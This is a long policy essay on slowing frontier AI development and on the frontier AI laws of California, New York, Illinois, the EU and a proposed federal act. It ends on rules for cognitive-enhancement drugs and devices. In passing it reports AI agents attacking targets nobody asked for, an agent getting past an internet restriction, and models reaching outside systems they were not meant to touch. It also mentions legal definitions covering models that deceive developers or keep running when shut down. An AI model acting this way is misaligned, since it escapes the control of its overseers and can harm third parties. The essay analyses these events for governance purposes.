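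These results are strong, but they assume a simple world with one firm, no rivals, and a regulator who can observe the technology's scale and stop it from growing. If the regulator knows little, even the best achievable worst-case result can be bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. So their theorems support a kind of rule, but someone could accept all of them and still want a very loose cap.

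### Whether the extra time makes AI safer

Delay can also help by giving people time to build protection. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how productive that work has to be. In his model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival overtake. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so his numbers don't cover the risk of a homemade virus, although defences against one also take time to build.

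The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and all of them together take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research were less than 17.2 ÷ 30 = 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the danger ceiling and the deadline.

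That minimum leaves no computing power for developing the model, so a workable plan needs somewhat more. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety and then repeats its normal development a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, development then takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the company puts the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

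The fall from 75% to 8% depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of it, a figure he chose to match the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk to 40%. Many people also think the starting risk is much lower than 75%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5% to 10%.

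Slowing development does not by itself make it safer. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the risk of each step to a stronger model, which is the same at any speed. Slower development prolongs the first risk without reducing the second, so a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the total risk.

The best time for a pause depends on how well lessons from old models apply to new ones. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause for safety work does the most good at the start, because what researchers learn protects every later model. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best start moves to month 9. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about the 2023 letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that studying the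 alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Gan assumes that the company obeys, and he represents the rival only by the deadline. He models agreements between countries separately. A government that accepted every result in these papers would still have to choose a number, find someone able to measure the risk, and deal with a company that disagreed.

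### The proposals of 2026

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. About a week later came AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, with four options that the US government could adopt on its own:

| Option | Example | Main difficulties |
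|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data first, and people would still find cheaper ways to run models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for safety research | Customers could generate training data and send it back, and safety research can make models more capable |
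| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as help with AI research |
| Maximum level of risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors could be wrong, or give in to pressure from companies or the government |

The AI Futures Project prefers the last option if the government can do it well, because a company could then earn the right to move faster by becoming safer. Fixed shares of computing power are easier to check, but most of the time they gain comes early, when the models are weaker and extra time is less valuable. The group acknowledges that its example of a 1% monthly risk per company is lax. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, while three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined 40% chance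 of losing control in about 17 months.

In 2023 Amodei rejected the idea of slowing AI development. He had changed his mind by September 2026, because AI was speeding up the development of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks took place that July, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make AI safer.

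In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles, two of which deal directly with pace. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The other principle would require companies to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

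Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. If a company takes 120 days to get from one model to the next, and its research stops completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. These rough figures are upper limits, because people can keep working with the older model during the wait.

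A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If AI had shortened the development cycle to 30 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by almost half, and a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. The limit would therefore slow development only slightly if the fear of runaway self-improvement is mistaken. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for its rule on older models, and hopes it will persuade people who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly.

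The US government has shown little enthusiasm for a general slowdown. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But his administration had already effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Holding back a release limits who can use a model, but the developer can still use it for research.

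### What companies did without a law

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past a restriction on internet access, and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

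Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Giving that up is a real sacrifice for one company but changes little worldwide, particularly when rivals carry on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic itself had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

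In each case the company chose what to pause and set its own standard for resuming. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a pause ended because the problem was solved or because waiting had become too expensive. Amodei would address this by letting independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says that companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also expects that a company could game a compulsory risk report. A legal speed limit would have the same weakness if the regulator had to rely on the company's own account of how it used its models.

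### The case against slowing down

Harris's objection about delayed cures applies to any general slowdown of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose faster AI would produce medicines that save a million lives a year. A one-year delay would then lead to a million deaths. It would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by only about 0.0125 percentage points. But it would cause more deaths than it prevented if all it did was stop an outbreak that was otherwise certain to kill 100,000 people. A general slowdown is therefore much easier to defend for people who think extinction is a serious possibility than for people who worry mainly about smaller attacks.

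Slowing down could also increase the danger. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself risky. For example, a society already exposed to engineered viruses might be safer if it developed a good defence quickly.

Research could also resume faster after a one-off pause than it ran before. In Gan's scenario, a company that paused for a year would have four times the computing power by the end. If it then went back to its previous practices, its research would run about twice as fast as before the pause. This is a good reason to prefer a continuing limit to a pause that ends all at once.

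Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. As Freedom Bunker reports, he points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out competitors. The AI Futures Project shares some of this concern. Where the government might be malicious or incompetent, it prefers simple limits on computing power because they apply equally to every company, whereas an official could use a subjective risk assessment to punish a company the government disliked.

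Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would help against amateur poisoners but do little about acceleration inside the companies.

Foreign competition limits how long a country can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. If that is right, the United States could use some of its lead for safety work, but only once. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to protect the lead with restrictions on chip exports and better defences against theft.

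Other critics, including the sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence, think a slowdown is too weak. Amodei calls a full pause both infeasible and undesirable. Zvi replies that these are separate claims, and that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every country and company.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A speed limit slows protective work along with dangerous work unless the rules distinguish between them. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Defensive acceleration, a term popularised in 2023 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, emphasises building defences faster, which usually takes funding rather than prohibitions.

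The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Suppose a new kind of weapon will be available in 10 years and a good defence against it in 12, which leaves two dangerous years. Slowing all research to 80% of its normal speed would move the dates to 12.5 and 15 years and lengthen the dangerous period to two and a half. Slowing only the work on the weapon to 80% would make the defence available half a year before the weapon. Speeding up work on the defence by slightly over a quarter, without slowing the weapon, would give the same lead. A general slowdown still helps if people use the time for something that the slowdown doesn't affect, such as passing laws or improving ventilation in buildings.

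The same choice exists inside an AI company, which can move computing power towards safety without delaying its models. In his paper on the allocation of computing power, Gan considers taking the power for extra safety research from customer services, while capability research keeps its share. If customers give up about 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. His plan with a year's delay reduces the risk much more, but this one burdens customers far less and gives a rival no chance to catch up.

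All of this requires the regulator to know which work is protective. Better ventilation and disease surveillance are easy to classify because they are of little use to an attacker. But a program that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, attacker or defender, and a drug-discovery system needed only a different instruction to design thousands of toxic molecules. Gordon and Ragonese's plan to reserve cognitive enhancement for people working on moral enhancement has the same problem, since research on how to change people's motives could also help someone manipulate them.

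AI safety research is hard to classify too. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. It projects that devoting 25% of computing power to safety would advance capability as much as devoting another 5% to capability directly. Since the proposal leaves only 5% for capability research, this side effect would double the effective amount.

Its solution is to make companies publish the results of their safety research, along with most of the code. Any company that passed off capability research as safety work would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would not have to judge the purpose of every experiment. This is ingenious, but it would be dangerous in biology. If a laboratory working on vaccines discovered how a virus could evade them, publication would give the discovery to people who might use the virus as a weapon.

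## Legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI

Any speed limit on AI would need an authority that knows which companies build the most capable models, what those models can do, and when one has gone wrong. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that give authorities some of this information. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' Senate Bill 315 takes effect the same day, but its requirements for audits and safety frameworks begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

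Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so the biggest differences are between the states and the EU.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
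| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Risk assessment | Developer must evaluate and reduce risks, and document this for the Commission | Developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new model | Much as in California | Much as in California |
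| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | Commission can fine a developer and restrict or withdraw a model | Attorney General can sue for penalties | Attorney General can sue for penalties | Attorney General can sue for penalties |
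| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the highest EU fine would be about $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's highest penalty for one violation.

### Who has to comply

Under the state laws, developers with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from the safety framework requirement, but they must still report incidents and publish some information about their frontier models. The EU has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission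 can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, its test results and how many businesses use it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count spending as well as revenue. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. It also starts at 10^26 operations. A "large" developer is one that over the previous three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company might be about to build. But a developer has to meet both thresholds, so a company with investors' money but no revenue would escape the framework and the audits however much it spent.

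### How a compute threshold wears out

Legislators like to count training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and nobody has to agree on a test of what the model can do. The drawback is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

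C ÷ g^t

With a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to build now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is about a ninth of the computation that brings a model under the state laws.

Estimates of g differ a good deal. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed for a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which makes g about 2.8. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that g was about 4.

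| Yearly improvement (g) | Where the figure comes from | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time until the capability falls below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Image recognition, 2020 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 53 months |
| 2.8 | Language models, central estimate | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 5.3 | Language models, fast end of the interval | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |

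The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but this keeps models of a given ability covered for only one and a half to four and a half years longer. These estimates are based on how well models label images or predict text, which may be a poor guide to how fast the computation needed for a dangerous skill falls. A developer can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities with very little computation by training it on the large model's answers.

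Cheaper training also lets smaller companies build capable models. New York's original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). If the cost of matching a model just over both limits fell to a third each year, an equivalent would cost about $11 million after two years, even if computers got no cheaper. A company with revenue far below $500 million could afford that.

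The obvious fix is to change the threshold, and the EU Commission can raise or lower its own. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the bill's threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. This is odd, because the bill also requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. An upward-only threshold does spare small companies, as the sponsors want. It also suits a rule meant to move with the frontier while society prepares for older capabilities. But in biology, building those defences can take longer than it takes for a model to become cheap.

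A capability test would measure more directly what legislators care about. But a developer can run one only after training the model, and a test can stop distinguishing between models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 models outscored the human experts, so a rule for models that are "better than experts" would have covered them all. It is probably best to use several measures in sequence. Developers would have to run the tests if their computation or spending were high enough, and the results would determine which duties follow. The EU's power to designate individual models is a step towards this, though the Commission would first have to learn that a small developer's model existed.

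### What developers assess, and who checks

The state laws cover "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose such a risk, what it does about the risk, and how it stops people from stealing the model. But the company chooses its own thresholds. If it decides that a model may be released until it can guide a complete beginner through every step, the law holds the company only to that standard.

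EU law goes further than California's because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. But much of what developers write under EU law goes only to the Commission, whereas anyone can read the frameworks required by California's law and complain about them.

The new element in Illinois is the outside auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. The audit will catch a company that promises to test every model and then skips a test. But a company with a weak framework could pass every year, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework and has no mandate to demand a better one.

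To deal with this, the FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have a yearly compliance audit. A very large developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the government, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about any faults, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

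Under the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $200 billion and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Because the test weighs each model separately, companies could release ten such models a year for ten years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and could use them to cap risk, but the bill does not require a cap.

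It is unclear whether anyone can do these audits yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that federal proposals relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not exist, and that creating them would take years. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says legislators should first define what an audit measures. He has a point, but the start date in Illinois leaves about a year to work on a definition, and auditors will learn partly by doing audits.

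Auditors might also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that his state was still looking for a way to prevent this. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial stake in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a disaster happened. Perhaps no firm would take the job without that protection, since one mistake could bankrupt it, but the protection leaves verifiers with little reason to be strict beyond the threat of losing their licence.

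### Incidents, and the power to stop a model

Several times in 2026, models under test gained access to outside systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. California might not require a developer to report such an event if nobody was hurt, even when the model broke into another company's computers. The state counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

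Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control would count as an incident even if it injured no one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident need not involve any harm. This definition is much better for a regulator who wants to prevent a catastrophe, because near misses are the only evidence available beforehand. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had happened. They would report to the Commerce Department in confidence, so that they don't reveal the weakness to other attackers.

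The EU's law is the only one passed so far that gives an authority clear power over the model itself. The European Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, though the company could still use it elsewhere.

The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would go like this:

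1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which lasts 90 days and is renewable only on a new finding.

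A company could therefore have to keep a model switched off for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the order again. Before the final order, courts could intervene only on constitutional claims. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also apply to new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not simply train a replacement on them.

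The bill limits these strong powers in a way that companies may welcome. No federal official, not even the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. If the government cited such a risk to impose another restriction like the one it placed on Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June, but did not follow the bill's procedure, the affected company could ask a court to strike it down.

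An emergency power is less suited to dealing with gradual acceleration. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and a cautious Secretary might not apply that to a model that makes thousands of people slightly more capable of building a weapon. The order would also do little about the industry's normal pace of development or about open-weight models already in circulation.

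### Internal use, misuse and developers out of reach

A company can speed up research with a model it never releases. The state laws partly cover this. California requires large developers to include internal use in their frameworks and to send the state summaries of the risks from that use, normally every three months. Illinois will require regular summaries too, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The EU's duties apply only when a developer places a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

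None of these laws requires anyone to approve internal use. Quarterly summaries may also be too slow if AI begins to build its own successors. A company that had shortened its development cycle to 30 days could develop three generations between summaries. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by extending the verifier's work to internal use, because a verifier who finds that an earlier approval no longer holds must report it within seven days.

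The definitions leave room for argument about biological misuse. California excludes any risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This seems reasonable, since a company shouldn't be punished for repeating a textbook. But AI probably helps beginners mostly by explaining published methods, and a few people in the Active Site trial succeeded with the internet alone. A developer could claim that its model adds nothing to public information. A regulator could answer that personal advice on a failed experiment is not public information. The FRONTIER Act's wording, assistance "that is not publicly available", suits the regulator slightly better because it refers to assistance rather than information, though the bill keeps the same exclusion for public information.

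California's definition has a larger gap on cyberattacks. It covers a model that carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight, and a model that gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not one that gives expert help to a human hacker who directs the attack. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. Even then, the risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage, so ten thousand small frauds would not count.

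Both New York's law and the EU's can apply to foreign developers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. The EU's covers anyone who offers a model there. In practice, this works for companies with customers, offices or bank accounts to lose. A foreign laboratory that puts a model online for free and has no business in New York can ignore a penalty of $1 million. So can a domestic developer unknown to the state, although it could at least be subpoenaed.

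These laws are best suited to a handful of large, mostly American companies that want to sell to the public. As the threshold becomes outdated, a growing share of the people who could build a dangerous model will have no duties under these laws.

### The federal position in December 2026

The United States had no federal frontier-model law at the start of December 2026, only voluntary arrangements. In June President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies review new frontier models if the developer agrees (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police". The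 promises overlap with what Illinois law will require from 2028, but nobody can sue a company for breaking them.

The November midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This changes which bills get a vote more than which become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Trump remains president until January 2029, and to override his veto they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

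The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the new Congress meets in January. Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement and widen the duty to report incidents. It would also override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her office published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

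Other members want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

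The ban's reach depends heavily on how a court would combine these criteria. If one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing models such as Anthropic's Fable 5, which sped up the research task in METR's pilot study. If a model had to meet all of them, a company could release a very dangerous model as long as it shut down when asked. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a narrower bill that would prohibit only models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

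None of the speakers on Keith's panel in December was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some progress, while Fiefia thought bipartisan work in the states was more promising.

### One national rulebook or many

Technology companies would prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones. The CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects if businesses adopt AI faster, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the CCIA's own assumptions. Schruers adds that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses, which may leave a state rather than pay lawyers to work out what its laws require.

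This complaint applies poorly to the frontier laws, though it is fair about state AI laws in general. The frontier laws cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. The laws also differ mainly in strictness, so a developer who reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, provided it sends a copy to each state. Davis Wright Tremaine even says the three states have in effect created a national standard, because no large developer will avoid all of them.

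State audit requirements could still conflict. If Illinois accepted one method and another state required a different one, a company might have to pay for two audits that produced the same findings. A federal standard would help, and states might well support it.

The states mainly reply that they have acted while Congress has not. Fiefia calls them laboratories of democracy and says Congress can learn from their experiments. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and he objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum requirements into the maximum.

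Trahan and Obernolte responded by narrowing the override. The July bill would block only state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. But the bill no longer includes the three-year limit, so the narrower override would be permanent.

It would also create a gap between state and federal rules. The July text does not delay the override, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the verifiers would start even later. A state might therefore have to stop enforcing its own rules long before the federal ones began. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their replacements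 are ready, and it is hard to see a good argument against this.

The federal government has also tried to restrain the states without a statute. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which resembled California's law, and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. A court may have to settle that, but the Utah case shows that a White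 House letter can be enough to stop a state bill from passing.

Trahan's November redraft would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed, which removes Carson's objection but also most of the industry's reason to support the bill. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are stricter. For example, the federal law might require developers to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, while a state allows 15 days but also requires reports of many smaller incidents. Each law would protect the public better in one respect. Unless Congress requires the laws to be compared duty by duty and says who will compare them, companies and states could spend years in court over which is stricter.

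## Rules for drugs, devices and genetic methods that raise cognitive ability

Medical, drug control and privacy laws govern cognitive enhancement. Unlike the frontier AI laws, which legislators wrote to prevent catastrophes, these laws mostly protect the person who takes the drug, wears the device or grows from the embryo. They also affect how many enhanced people there will be and how soon, and the argument that enhancement speeds up dangerous technology depends on both.

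### Drugs

Medicines regulators approve drugs to treat disorders. To sell a drug in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use, such as methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or modafinil for narcolepsy. Greely and colleagues point out that governments restrict these drugs because of concerns about safety and abuse, not because the drugs might enhance anyone.

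Healthy people therefore have to get these drugs indirectly. Some find a doctor who will prescribe them off-label, for a purpose the regulator has not reviewed. American doctors may generally do this, but a prescription for a controlled drug such as amphetamine must serve a legitimate medical purpose, so a doctor who prescribes it to help a healthy student study takes a legal risk. Others buy pills from people with prescriptions. Greely and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 7% of US university students had used stimulants to study, and on some campuses up to 25% had done so in a single year. The survey is old, but it suggests that the threat of prison does not deter many students.

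The definition of a disorder can also expand. In 2004 the FDA approved modafinil for people whose night shifts leave them excessively sleepy. A chemist who works nights could lawfully take it to stay alert, and it is hard to say whether that is treatment or enhancement.

The United States also limits supply. Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration sets a quota for how much amphetamine and methylphenidate manufacturers may produce, based on its estimate of medical and scientific needs. Of all the rules on enhancement, this one comes closest to a cap on overall use. But the agency uses it to prevent abuse, and the quota can rise when doctors write more prescriptions. A cut large enough to stop healthy users would also leave many patients with ADHD without treatment.

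### Devices and brain data

A brain implant has to pass a medical regulator's review. The United States regulates consumer headsets more loosely, and its rules depend heavily on what the manufacturer claims the product does. FDA guidance from 2016 lets low-risk "wellness" products avoid review. Its examples of products that do not qualify include a brain stimulator marketed to improve memory, but a company can sell a similar stimulator for relaxation and let customers infer other benefits. CBS News' *What's the age of your brain?* reports that people can buy dozens of consumer brain devices online, including a headband that combines electrical stimulation with feedback on the wearer's brain activity.

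The EU has closed much of this gap. Its Medical Device Regulation covers equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if the manufacturer claims no medical purpose. This is a useful precedent for regulating enhancement devices by their effect on the body, without having to decide whether the user is ill.

Most new law on neurotechnology deals with privacy instead. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court heard a complaint from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment and then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his brain data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

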